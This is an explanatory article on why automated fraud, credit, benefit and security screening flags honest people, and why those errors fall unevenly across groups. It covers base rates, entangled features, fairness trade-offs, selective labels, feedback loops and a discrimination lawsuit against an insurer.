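# False positives in automated fraud, credit and security screening: how ordinary behaviour comes to look suspicious

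## What does automated risk screening do, and what is an entangled feature?

Automated risk screening uses software to pick out the few payments, applications, claims or travellers that may involve fraud or danger. Banks screen card payments and transfers, lenders screen credit applicants, benefit agencies screen claims, and border and airport authorities screen passengers and their luggage. There are too many cases for people to inspect each one. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB), puts the number of card payments in the European Economic Area in 2024 at about 111 billion, of which about 17 million were fraudulent.

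A flag is a screening system's decision to treat a case as suspicious. The software cannot detect fraud directly, so it relies on signs such as a purchase in an unfamiliar country or an income that jumps from month to month. It flags some honest people because they produce the same signs, some far more often than others.

### One payment, from the terminal to the telephone call

Suppose a woman from Ghent pays for dinner in Marrakesh with her Belgian bank card. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes the layers of control that such a payment goes through. The restaurant's terminal queries the card issuer's server and checks the PIN, the number of attempts, the balance, the spending limit and whether the card is active. Her payment passes these checks and then the blocking rules, which are if-then statements that fraud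 investigators write by hand. One example in the chapter denies any internet payment to an unsecured website. Blocking rules use only the payment request and ignore the cardholder's past, so they have to be quick and very precise.

A payment request contains little more than an amount, a time, a merchant and a place, so the system now adds figures from the card's history, such as the average amount spent, the number of payments that day and the location of earlier purchases. The resulting inputs are called features. *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing fraud rules, gives the number of payments on a card in the last hour as a typical feature. Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, derived 237 features for each payment at a large multinational bank, while Visa (2024) advertises a score that draws on more than 500 attributes and two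 years of account history. For the dinner, the features that matter compare the location of this purchase, in Morocco, with that of earlier ones, in Belgium.

Features become a score in one of two ways. An investigator can write a scoring rule, such as the handbook's example, which gives a fraud score of 0.95 to any payment made within an hour of a payment on another continent. Nobody can carry a card from Ghent to Marrakesh in an hour, so a thief may have copied it. But a subscription that renews with an American company while the woman is eating could meet the same condition, if the bank records the merchant's country for online payments. Engineers can instead train a statistical model on past payments labelled "fraudulent" or "genuine", and the model then computes a probability of fraud for each new payment. It can pick up combinations of features that no investigator has thought of, but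 investigators cannot read or edit it as they can a rule. These models have grown large. *TransactionGPT* (2025) describes one that Visa researchers trained on billions of real payment records, and reports that it was significantly better than a competitive production model at detecting anomalous transactions.

A score on its own changes nothing for the customer. The bank has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags a payment, and often it chooses two. *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026), a proposal for automated payment decisions, writes the rule out. With R for the risk score and θ₁ and θ₂ for the two thresholds:

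- approve if R < θ₁
- review if θ₁ ≤ R < θ₂
- decline if R ≥ θ₂

Each institution sets its own θ₁ and θ₂, so a payment for the same dinner with the same score can go through at one bank and fail at another. Banks also apply their own rules between the score and the action. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a retail banking process in which some of these rules are based on the fraud score and others on the business consequences of refusing a customer. A bank can therefore apply a crude rule to the score from a carefully built model, and a review of the model alone will miss that rule.

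The bank can then approve the payment, ask the customer to confirm it by text message, decline it, or freeze the card. If she does not reply, perhaps because her phone is at the hotel, the alert goes to a specialist. A false decline is a legitimate payment that the bank refuses because it looked like fraud. What she notices depends on when the bank scores the payment. In the handbook's design, scoring comes just after authorisation, so she pays for dinner and then finds her card blocked at the taxi rank. Visa sells a tool that lets the issuing bank decline during authorisation, in which case the dinner payment itself is refused.

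Investigators call the cardholder and record whether the transaction was genuine or fraudulent, and the system uses these labels in later training. They can check only a few alerts a day, and the handbook warns that they may ignore further ones when too many turn out to be false. This gives a bank a practical reason to keep the threshold high, in addition to not annoying its customers.

### The same steps outside payments

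A lender starts from an application form and a credit file, derives features such as missed payments and debt relative to income, computes a score, and approves the application, asks for documents or refuses. Credit scores are usually higher for safer borrowers, so the lender refuses applicants who score below the threshold rather than above it. A benefit agency starts from a claim and other departments' records, and may pay, demand evidence, suspend payment or send the case to an official, which is called a referral. An airport or border authority starts from booking data, a passport or a scanner image, and may search the traveller, interview them or stop them from boarding.

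Fraud detection and credit scoring have begun to share underlying models. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business cash flow, describes a family of models called PRAGMA. Its developers trained a common core on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users, then adapted it to credit scoring, fraud detection and other tasks. If the core represents some patterns of financial behaviour badly, the same customer could in principle suffer both when making a payment and when applying for a loan.

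Many screening systems use no machine learning. Some consist only of hand-written rules. Others are data matches, in which software compares two lists and flags matches or discrepancies. It might check passenger names against a watch list, or benefit claims against travel records, as Britain did with child benefit. A data match produces no score, but someone still has to set a threshold, such as how many weeks abroad count as having left the country or how similar two spellings must be to count as the same name. Biased training data cannot explain a false positive in either kind of system, because neither is trained on data.

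### Four outcomes, and two rates that people confuse

A screening decision has four possible outcomes. The system can flag a fraudulent case (a true positive) or a legitimate one (a false positive), and it can pass a fraudulent case (a false negative) or a legitimate one (a true negative). The numbers below are an invented example of a day on which a bank screens 100,000 payments.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
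|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 320 | 99,580 | 99,900 |
| Total | 400 | 99,600 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are real wrongdoing, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that the system flags, here 320 of 99,900, or about 0.3%. The hit rate, also called precision or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are real wrongdoing, here 80 of 400, or 20%.

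The last two figures both use the same 320 honest customers, one as a share of all honest customers and the other as a share of everyone flagged. A bank can therefore have a false positive rate of 0.3% even though four in five (80%) of its flags are wrong. Calling the 80% a "false positive rate" is misleading, because a rate that high would mean the bank flags nearly 80,000 honest payments a day, when it flags 320.

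The abbreviation "FPR" makes the confusion worse because it can stand for either a rate or a ratio. *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues, 2024) uses FPR for the false positive rate and FP-ratio for the number of false positives divided by the number of true positives, which is 4 in the table. Visa's marketing material uses FPR for "False Positive Ratio". To interpret an FPR in a report on fraud screening, a reader has to find out which denominator was used.

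The example's 20% hit rate matches an estimate, cited by Wedge and colleagues, that one in five payments that banks declare fraudulent really are. Its base rate of 0.1% does not exaggerate how rare fraud is, since the European figures for 2024 come to 0.015%, or about one card payment in 6,500. As fraud becomes rarer, a high hit rate becomes harder to maintain, even with a very small false positive rate.

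Both rates describe the burden on honest customers. Measuring how much fraud the system stops requires recall (also called the true positive rate), the share of fraudulent cases that the system flags, which here is 80 of 100. Lowering the threshold can catch some of the 20 missed cases, but it will usually also add to the 320 false positives.

### What makes a feature entangled

An entangled feature is a piece of information that signals wrongdoing but is also common in some legitimate way of life, so the model cannot use it to detect wrongdoing without also counting it against people who live that way.

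The foreign transaction is the standard example. In the European data, cross-border payments make up about 20% of card payments and about 70% of card fraud. They are therefore about 3.5 times as common among fraudulent payments as among legitimate ones, and a bank that ignored this would lose useful evidence. Yet the same data imply that only about one cross-border payment in 1,900 is fraudulent. The category includes online purchases through foreign payment providers as well as travel, and card fraud is concentrated online, with a fraud rate of 0.068% for remote payments against 0.003% for payments in person. When someone pays for dinner in Marrakesh with a foreign card and a PIN, the payment belongs to a risky category because it is cross-border and to a safe one because it is made in person.

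How strongly a foreign payment suggests fraud also depends on the person. Suppose a man in Strasbourg does half his shopping across the Rhine in Germany. If thieves would use his card as they use other people's, a thief's payment is only 1.4 times as likely as his own to be cross-border (70% against 50%), so a cross-border payment is very weak evidence of fraud. A model that gives foreign payments their average weight will overestimate the risk every time he shops in Germany. A model that also has his shopping history can do better, which is why systems compute features from past behaviour. How entangled a feature is therefore depends on what other information the system has, and entanglement is worst for people whose history is short or whose habits have just changed.

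European payment law treats location as a warning sign. A payment firm may skip the extra identity check on a low-risk online payment only if its real-time analysis has found none of six warning factors, including abnormal spending, an abnormal payer location and a high-risk payee location. The EBA's *Application of Transaction Risk Analysis (TRA) exemption* adds that the firm should check for all six as far as possible.

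Absence from the country works in a similar way in benefit screening. Where a benefit depends on residence, a claimant who has emigrated and kept receiving the benefit will show a long absence, and so will one who spent ten weeks abroad nursing her father. Their exit records may be identical, and a border database does not record whether the second claimant still has her home in the country, which is the difference between them.

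Irregular income can be a sign of undeclared work, money laundering or a borrower who will miss repayments. Roofers, fruit pickers and session musicians also earn irregular incomes in an ordinary year. More detail about the deposits may not help distinguish these cases, because honest and dishonest deposits can look exactly alike.

An entangled feature differs from a data error. If the border system registers a departure but misses the return, the record is false and can be corrected. The record of the daughter's ten weeks abroad is accurate, but an official draws a false conclusion from it, so correcting the database won't help her. Both faults can occur in the same system, and they look much the same from the outside because in either case a letter arrives and the payments stop.

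A proxy is a feature that stands in for a characteristic the model is not given, as distance from home can stand in for migration background. Kamalaruban and colleagues trained fraud models on public synthetic data and found that removing sensitive attributes such as gender did not reduce bias, probably because other features carried the same information. Synthetic data cannot show how large this effect is at a real bank, but the same thing can happen with real data. A proxy is linked to a group but need not be linked to fraud, whereas an entangled feature has a real link to fraud by definition, so dropping it can let some fraud through. Many features are both. For example, regular transfers to another country can be a sign of money laundering and can also show fairly reliably who has family there.

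"Entanglement" has other meanings in machine learning. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) uses it for the way a model mixes its inputs, so that engineers cannot change one in isolation. If they remove a feature or change its distribution, the weights on all the others may shift. The paper calls this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". For example, a bank that removes the country of purchase from its screening model may find after retraining that the model relies on the currency or the hour of the day instead.

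A separate line of research tries to learn disentangled representations, which split data into the distinct factors that produced them. *Representation Learning* (2012) set this out as an aim for the field. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues noted that the field still had no agreed formal definition, and proved that unlabelled data alone cannot yield such a representation without built-in assumptions about the model and the data. Even a perfect disentangled representation would not remove the overlap between honest and dishonest behaviour that makes a feature entangled in screening. It would isolate "this person is abroad" as a separate factor, but with the same value for the emigrant and for the daughter at her father's bedside.

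## Why are most flagged people innocent, and why do the errors fall unevenly?

Suppose a bank screens 1,000,000 card payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. 60% of the fraudulent payments are made abroad, compared with 3% of the honest ones. The bank adopts a crude rule that flags every foreign payment. The rule catches 600 frauds but also flags 29,970 honest payments (3% of 999,000), so only about 2% of the 30,570 flagged payments are fraudulent.

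Fraudulent payments are 20 times as likely as honest ones to be foreign (60% against 3%), so a foreign payment is a useful warning sign. But honest payments outnumber frauds by 999 to 1 overall, and still by about 50 to 1 among foreign payments. People who hear that most fraud is foreign may wrongly conclude that most foreign payments are fraud. Statisticians call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, after lawyers who argue that a match too rare to be a coincidence must mean guilt.

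### How strong a sign would have to be

The likelihood ratio of a sign is the share of wrongdoers who show it divided by the share of honest people who show it, here 60% / 3% = 20. Bayes' rule, written with odds, is then a single multiplication:

odds of fraud after the flag = odds of fraud before it × likelihood ratio

For the bank, 1/999 × 20 is about 1/50. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, a paper on tools that predict violence by defendants awaiting trial, turns the rule round to find the likelihood ratio that a given hit rate requires. With p for the base rate and h for the hit rate:

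likelihood ratio ≥ h/(1 − h) × (1 − p)/p

| Base rate | Needed for a 20% hit rate | Needed for a 50% hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.25 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 25 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 250 | 999 |
| 1 in 6,500 (European card payments, 2024) | 1,625 | 6,499 |

The system in the earlier example of 100,000 payments, where 20% of flags were correct, had a likelihood ratio of about 250 (80% / 0.32%). At the European fraud rate, fewer than 4% of its flags would be correct. Pollanen estimates that current pretrial tools reach likelihood ratios of only 2 to 6. With a ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3%, a "high risk of violence" label is correct about one time in nine.

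The limit applies to any method, including human judgement, because it depends only on how well the flag separates the two kinds of case. Engineers often recalibrate a model by rescaling its scores to match observed frequencies. Pollanen proves that this does not change the likelihood ratio as long as the ranking of cases stays the same. The bank could relabel a score of 0.95 as "2% likely to be fraud", which would be more accurate, but it would still flag the same payments at the equivalent threshold.

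A common measure of accuracy, the AUC (area under the curve), can also hide the problem because it does not depend on the base rate. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrongdoer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent person. An AUC of 0.70 can go with a hit rate (the share of flagged cases that are real) of about 70% where half of all cases are real, and about 10% where 3% are.

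A system can flag mostly innocent people even if it requires many coincidences at once. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that monitors 1,000 attributes, each of which an innocent person matches with a probability of 0.5%, and flags anyone with at least 15 matches. The chance of an innocent person matching 15 attributes named in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But the system counts any 15 matches, and an innocent person has five on average, so it would flag about 226 innocent people in a city of a million. If the city also had ten real targets and the system flagged them all, about 4% of the people flagged would be real targets.

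### One rule, two groups

The customers can be divided into two groups. Group A makes 10% of all payments, and 12% of its honest payments are foreign, perhaps because its members work across a border or have family abroad. Group B makes the other 90%, and 2% of its honest payments are foreign. The overall share of honest payments that are foreign is still 3%. Fraud is equally common in both groups, and thieves use cards stolen from either group in the same way.

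| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest payments | 99,900 | 899,100 |
| Honest payments flagged | 11,988 | 17,982 |
| False positive rate | 12% | 2% |
| Fraudulent payments | 100 | 900 |
| Fraudulent payments flagged | 60 | 540 |
| Hit rate | 0.5% | 2.9% |

Group A's false positive rate is six times group B's, so A has 40% of the false positives although it makes only 10% of the payments. An honest customer who makes 200 payments a year can expect 24 flags in group A and four in group B. A flag is also much weaker evidence of fraud in group A, where about 200 honest payments are flagged for each fraudulent one, compared with 33 in group B.

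The bank needs no record of who belongs to which group for this to happen. Let x stand for everything the system uses about a case. In the example x is only "home" or "abroad", but it could be several hundred features. For a group g:

FPR(g) = Σₓ P(flag | x) × P(x | honest, g)

P(flag | x) is the probability that the system flags a case with feature values x. It is the same for both groups because the system uses only x. P(x | honest, g) is the share of honest cases in group g with those values. The group's false positive rate is the sum of the product of these two probabilities over all values of x. For group A, this is 1 × 0.12 for foreign payments plus 0 × 0.88 for domestic ones, or 12%.

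Subtracting one group's sum from the other's shows where the gap comes from:

FPR(A) − FPR(B) = Σₓ P(flag | x) × [P(x | honest, A) − P(x | honest, B)]

The gap disappears if honest people in both groups behave alike, or if the system flags every kind of case equally often, as a random check does. Otherwise it disappears only if the differences happen to cancel out. A more lenient rule does not remove it. If the bank flags half of foreign payments and 0.1% of domestic ones, the rates fall to 6.1% for A and 1.1% for B, so A's is still more than five times B's. Giving the system a second feature can help, because it changes x.

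Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) note in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that scoring rules that use a person's features but not their group can still be biased between groups.

Pollanen's paper on pretrial tools gives an example similar to the travel one. Two groups of defendants commit violent offences at the same rate, 3%, and the offenders in both have similar records. Among people who would not offend, each of ten risk factors appears in 15% of the less policed group and 35% of the more heavily policed group, because more contact with the police leaves more entries on file. Applying the same cutoff to both groups produces a false positive rate of 1.1% and a hit rate of 64% in the less policed group, compared with 14.8% and 11% in the more heavily policed group.

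Pollanen calculated these figures from assumed parameters, and the size of the gap depends on those assumptions. In a variant where offenders in the heavily policed group also have more risk factors, the gap in hit rates shrinks from roughly sixfold to about fivefold. The assumption that wrongdoers look alike in both groups is easier to defend for stolen cards, where the thief does not take on the owner's travel habits, than for benefit fraud, where the wrongdoer is the claimant.

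### When fraud is more common in one group

The travel example keeps fraud equally common in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examines what happens when base rates differ, using an equation that holds for any yes-or-no screening rule in any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p/(1 − p) is the number of frauds per honest case in the group.
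- PPV is the hit rate, so (1 − PPV)/PPV is the number of false positives per true positive.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of frauds that the system misses, so 1 − FNR is recall.

The equation follows from the definitions of its terms. Frauds per honest case, multiplied by the share of frauds caught, gives true positives per honest case. Multiplying that by false positives per true positive gives false positives per honest case, which is the false positive rate. For the whole bank, 1/999 × 49.95 × 0.6 is 3%, as it should be.

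Suppose thieves target group A's cards twice as often as group B's, so the base rates are 0.2% and 0.1%. The bank has replaced its crude rule with a better model, which has a hit rate of 20% and a recall of 60% in both groups. The equation then gives false positive rates of 0.48% in group A and 0.24% in group B. Group A's honest customers face twice the rate of false alarms because thieves target their cards more often.

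The bank could bring A's false positive rate down to 0.24% by letting recall there fall to 30%, but this would leave A's customers less protected against theft. Or it could find a model that raises A's hit rate to 33% without losing recall, but then the two groups' hit rates would differ. When base rates differ, the groups cannot have the same hit rate, recall and false positive rate unless the system makes no false positives.

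Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be correct for either race. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were right. In these data 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If high-risk labels were equally likely to be correct for both races, and the same share of reoffenders in each group were labelled high-risk, that difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*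 (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the rates ProPublica measured as 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, a somewhat larger gap.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a companion result for scores, which applies before anyone chooses a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in either group who score 20%, 20% are real cases, and likewise for every other score.
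- Innocent people have the same average score in both groups.
- Wrongdoers have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. A short argument shows why. Call the average score of innocent people a and that of wrongdoers b, the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so:

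p × b + (1 − p) × a = p, which rearranges to a/(1 − b) = p/(1 − p)

The left side is the same for both groups, so the right side must be too, which means the base rates are equal. The only exception is a = 0 and b = 1, where the fraction on the left is undefined. In that case, every innocent person scores 0 and every wrongdoer scores 1, so prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

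Neither result makes the unequal error rates in the travel example unavoidable, because the two groups have the same base rate. Chouldechova's equation shows that when base rates and recall are equal, group A's higher false positive rate must come with a lower hit rate, so the rule serves A worse on both measures. The error rates differ because the bank knows too little about its customers' ordinary travel.

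Where base rates do differ, making groups equal on one measure makes them less equal on another. Darapaneni and colleagues simulated 20,000 people in two equal groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, and gave everyone a calibrated score. A common threshold of 50% produced similar hit rates (the share of flagged people who were guilty) of 73.1% and 68.5%, but false positive rates of 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 30% closed that gap by nearly tripling the group's false positive rate, to 26.9%. Its hit rate fell to 53.9%, and innocent people in the first group were flagged as often as before.

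### Whether unequal false positive rates prove bias

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a gap in false positive rates is poor evidence of discrimination. In their view, a fair system estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible and applies the same threshold to everyone. Even then, false positive rates will usually differ between groups. In Broward County, police rearrest about 21% of Black defendants for violent offences, against 12% of white defendants, so a larger share of Black defendants have an estimated risk above any given threshold. Some of the people above it would not have reoffended, and they count towards the false positive rate.

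Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. How a decision-maker treats people close to the threshold shows whether they apply the same standard to every group. The false positive rate also includes people far from the threshold, so it depends heavily on how risk is distributed within each group.

The same paper shows that a group's false positive rate can fall because the predictions have become less accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately worsened the predictions for Black defendants by grouping low-risk and high-risk people together and giving them all the average score. The false positive rates of the two races became equal once the AUC for Black defendants had dropped from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance. Which Black defendants the system would still detain then depended on luck rather than on who was riskiest.

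A group's false positive rate can also be misleading, because its denominator includes every honest payment. If group A's customers start paying for coffee by card instead of cash, they add thousands of honest domestic payments and their false positive rate falls, even though the bank still flags just as many of their foreign payments.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical essay, argues that fairness in screening should concern how a system weighs a possible false positive against a possible false negative in each case, given the information available. The essay also tries to explain why equal false positive rates seem fair. If officials knew for certain which people were innocent and still had to burden some of them by lottery, fairness might demand equal odds for innocent people in every group, and the false positive rate looks like a measure of those odds. Real screening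 differs because it has to be done without that knowledge.

These are good arguments against treating every gap as proof of bias, but they do not justify the rule that flags all foreign payments, which fails by Corbett-Davies and Goel's own standard. In the simplest version of their cost calculation, the bank should flag a payment if its risk exceeds c/b, where c is the cost of a flag and b is the value of stopping a fraud. If stopping a fraud is worth 100 times the cost of a flag, the threshold is 1%. The average foreign payment carries a risk of about 2%, so the rule appears justified. But that average combines a risk of 2.9% in group B with a risk of only 0.5% in group A, so the bank should let A's foreign payments through.

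Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a real case of the same kind. Women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with that score reoffended more than 60% of the time, because women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. A score calculated without gender therefore overstates women's risk, and the paper recommends taking gender into account. A bank might get a similar benefit from using each card's own travel history, without recording anyone's group.

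A gap in false positive rates is therefore a reason to check whether the system estimates risk equally well in each group. One way to start is with an outcome test, which compares hit rates between groups. In the travel example, those rates would be 0.5% and 2.9%. Any such check needs reliable records of who did wrong, but selective labels can undermine them because agencies learn the truth only about the cases they investigated or approved. Accurate risk estimates also do not make the burden on innocent people equal. Chouldechova shows that if a flag brings a fixed extra penalty, the average difference in penalty between innocent members of two groups is that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates.

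### Why strict thresholds widen the ratio

A bank or agency that receives too many complaints often requires more evidence before flagging anyone. This reduces false positives, but it can concentrate the remaining ones among fewer people.

In the November 2025 surveillance paper, Pollanen built a toy screening system from American census records of 30,162 people. It used 15 yes-or-no indicators, including self-employment, large capital gains, long working hours and foreign birth, and flagged anyone who matched at least a set number. The data contain no known wrongdoers, so every flag counted as false. Asian and Pacific Islander men matched an average of 3.68 indicators, about 2.5 times the average of 1.49 for Black women.

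| Matches required | Asian and Pacific Islander men flagged | Black women flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.6% | 16.9% | 4.1 |
| 4 | 51.3% | 5.9% | 8.7 |
| 5 | 34.3% | 2.2% | 15.5 |
| 6 | 19.5% | 0.6% | 30.3 |
| 7 | 7.7% | 0.1% | 107.1 |

The last ratio is unreliable. These groups contained 601 men and 1,399 women, so the published figures imply that 46 men and only one woman were flagged. A second flagged woman would have halved the ratio to about 54. The steady rise from three matches to six is better evidence, and over the whole range each additional required match roughly doubled the ratio. The choice of indicators determined which group was flagged most often, and many of them, such as marriage and a managerial job, have no obvious connection with crime. The experiment illustrates a mechanism but does not measure the size of the gap in any working system.

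In the travel example, suppose that everyone within a group travels equally often, and that the bank picks several of a customer's honest payments at random and flags the customer only if all of them were foreign. With one payment, the rates are 12% and 2%, a ratio of 6. With two, they are 12% × 12% = 1.44% and 2% × 2% = 0.04%, a ratio of 36. With three, they are 0.17% and 0.0008%, a ratio of 216. Each extra requirement lowers both rates, but it lowers B's by a much larger factor. A strict threshold flags only people far out in the tail of their group's distribution, where a modest difference in averages becomes a large difference in rates.

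This depends on the signs being independent. If the bank instead takes three payments in a row, most will come from the same trip. If the first is foreign, the next two probably are too, in either group, so the ratio stays much closer to six.

Pollanen concludes that adjusting thresholds cannot eliminate such disparities and that only equal data collection can. Pollanen acknowledges that a separate threshold for each group could equalise the rates, but the agency would have to know who belongs to which group and set a higher threshold for the more closely watched one. The emphasis on ratios also leaves out how much a stricter threshold reduces false flags for everyone. In the census data, the gap between the two groups shrank from 53 percentage points at three matches to under 8 at seven. In the travel example, an honest customer in group A's chance of being flagged falls from 12% to less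 than 0.2%.

Meanwhile, Group A's share of the false positives rises from 40% with one payment to 80% with two and 96% with three. A bank that tracks only the total would see it fall by more than 99%, and could easily miss that nearly all the customers it still wrongly flags come from Group A, which makes up a tenth of its customers.

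## How do credit and fraud models learn to distrust people they know little about?

The bank in the travel example knew which of its million payments were fraudulent. Real institutions have to find this out, and they do so more often for some people than for others. A model learns from labels, which record whether past cases turned out to be fraud or default, so it can learn little about people whose cases are unlabelled.

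Most labels for card payments come from cardholders. When a customer reports a strange charge on her statement, her bank may take the money back from the merchant, which is called a chargeback. The bank labels the reported payment fraudulent and treats undisputed payments as genuine. Some of these labels are wrong, because some people never read their statements and others dispute purchases they made themselves.

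Benefit fraud rarely has a victim who would notice it on a bank statement. Apart from tip-offs, an agency learns of fraud by investigating, so the labels used to train its model are the findings of past investigations. A lender gets its labels by waiting to see who repays. Credit scorers usually count a borrower as having defaulted once a payment is 90 days late, so a label can take months or years to arrive.

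### Cases without labels

An earlier decision often determines whether a label exists. If a lender refuses an application, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. If a bank declines a payment, the cardholder may confirm by text message that it was hers. But if she ignores the message and pays with another card, the bank cannot tell her from a thief who gave up. If the bank then counts the decline as a prevented fraud, the next model will be trained on the old model's guess as if it were a confirmed fraud.

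This is the problem of selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart conditions from electrocardiograms, traces its formal treatment in machine learning to Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017). They showed that outcomes produced by existing human decisions can severely limit what anyone can learn about making those decisions differently. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the problem as one multiplication:

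Y = Z × Y*

- Y* is the truth, for example 1 if a benefit claim is fraudulent and 0 if it is honest.
- Z is 1 if someone investigated the claim and 0 if nobody did.
- Y is the label in the records.

A fraudulent claim that nobody investigated (Y* = 1, Z = 0) is recorded as Y = 0, the same as an honest claim. An agency can tell the two apart only if it records which claims were investigated (Z) and uses that record in training.

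If a lender has always refused applicants with less than two years of credit history, its records can't show whether such applicants would have repaid. A model trained on those records has to extrapolate from people with longer histories. Statistical corrections for unrepresentative data usually assume that everyone had some chance of entering the data. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this assumption is rarely reasonable in such cases, because people whom human experts always screen out never appear among the cases with known outcomes.

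When a lender makes occasional exceptions to its rule, selective labels can instead make the model underestimate risk. Suppose 500 people with short histories apply, and loan officers approve 50 of them after reading letters from their employers. Two of the 50 default, or 4%. If the lender had approved the other 450, 45 of them would have defaulted, or 10%. The true rate for all 500 is 9.4%, but the model learns 4% because nobody entered the letters in the database. A lender that approved everyone on this basis would lose more than it expected, and might then stop lending to the whole group.

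*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring hidden factors of this kind leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. Without further assumptions, the lender knows only that between 2 and 452 of the 500 (0.4% to 90.4%) would have defaulted. To get a single answer, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* has to assume that selection was as good as random among people with the same recorded data, and that people of every kind had a real chance of selection. The employers' letters violate the first assumption, and the two-year rule violates the second.

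Selective labels also distort the tests meant to reveal such errors. If an agency investigates only the 100 claims its system flags and finds 20 frauds, all the fraud it knows about is among the flagged claims. Recall therefore appears to be 100%, even if the system missed another 200 frauds. Medical researchers have called this problem verification bias since at least 1983. It arises when only some patients, usually those who already look ill, get the definitive test.

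### How investigations produce more investigations

Selective labels become more harmful when each year's labels guide the next year's checks. Imagine a benefit agency that covers two districts, North and South, each with 20,000 claims, 5% of them fraudulent. The agency can investigate 1,000 claims a year, chosen at random within each district, and happens to start with 600 in North and 400 in South. Every year it moves 100 investigations to the district with more confirmed fraud.

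| Year | Investigated, North | Investigated, South | Confirmed, North | Confirmed, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 700 | 300 | 35 | 15 |
| 3 | 800 | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 900 | 100 | 45 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

By the fifth year the agency investigates 950 honest claimants in North, up from 570, and none in South. Its totals give no cause for alarm, because it confirms 50 frauds every year. A model trained on all 40,000 claims, with uninvestigated claims labelled honest, would learn from the first year's data that a claim from North is 1.5 times as likely to be fraudulent as one from South, and from the fourth year's that it is nine times as likely.

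How fast the imbalance grows depends on how the agency divides its investigations. If it divided them in proportion to confirmed fraud, the split would on average stay at 600 and 400, so the original imbalance would persist but not grow.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) examines such loops in software used to decide where police patrol. Officers discover incidents where they patrol, and those incidents feed the next prediction. The paper uses a mathematical model to prove why this can keep sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. Crimes that residents report weaken the loop but cannot remove it.

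Card fraud models are less prone to this feedback loop than benefit fraud models, because cardholders report fraud on approved payments whether or not the bank was suspicious. Those reports do not cover payments the bank declines. Benefit agencies depend more on what their own investigators find, and those findings drive the loop.

Ensign and colleagues also showed that changing only the software's inputs can stop the loop and let it learn the true rates. The agency could divide confirmed frauds by investigations in each of the two districts and find the same 5% rate. This works only because the agency picks claims at random within a district. If investigators in North chose the most suspicious claims and those in South did not, the two rates would no longer be comparable, and a control group of randomly chosen claims would be a safer guide.

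### The lawsuit against State Farm

*Huskey v. State Farm*, a case in Illinois, concerns an alleged loop of this kind in home insurance. Jacqueline Huskey sued in December 2022 after delays in a hail claim for her roof, and Riian Wynn joined the suit in 2023. Both are Black homeowners who insured with State Farm, the largest home insurer in the United States. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company uses software to predict which claims may be fraudulent or complex, and that it sends Black policyholders' claims for extra scrutiny more often. The Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group quoted in the complaint, argues that bias in such software would reinforce itself because "[y]ou can't find fraud in a claim you don't investigate."

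The statistical evidence is a 2021 survey by the polling company YouGov of 648 white and 151 Black State Farm policyholders in six Midwestern states.

| Reported experience | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Claim paid within a month | 39% | 30% |
| Asked for extra paperwork | 46% | 64% |
| Three or more interactions with staff | 49% | 58% |

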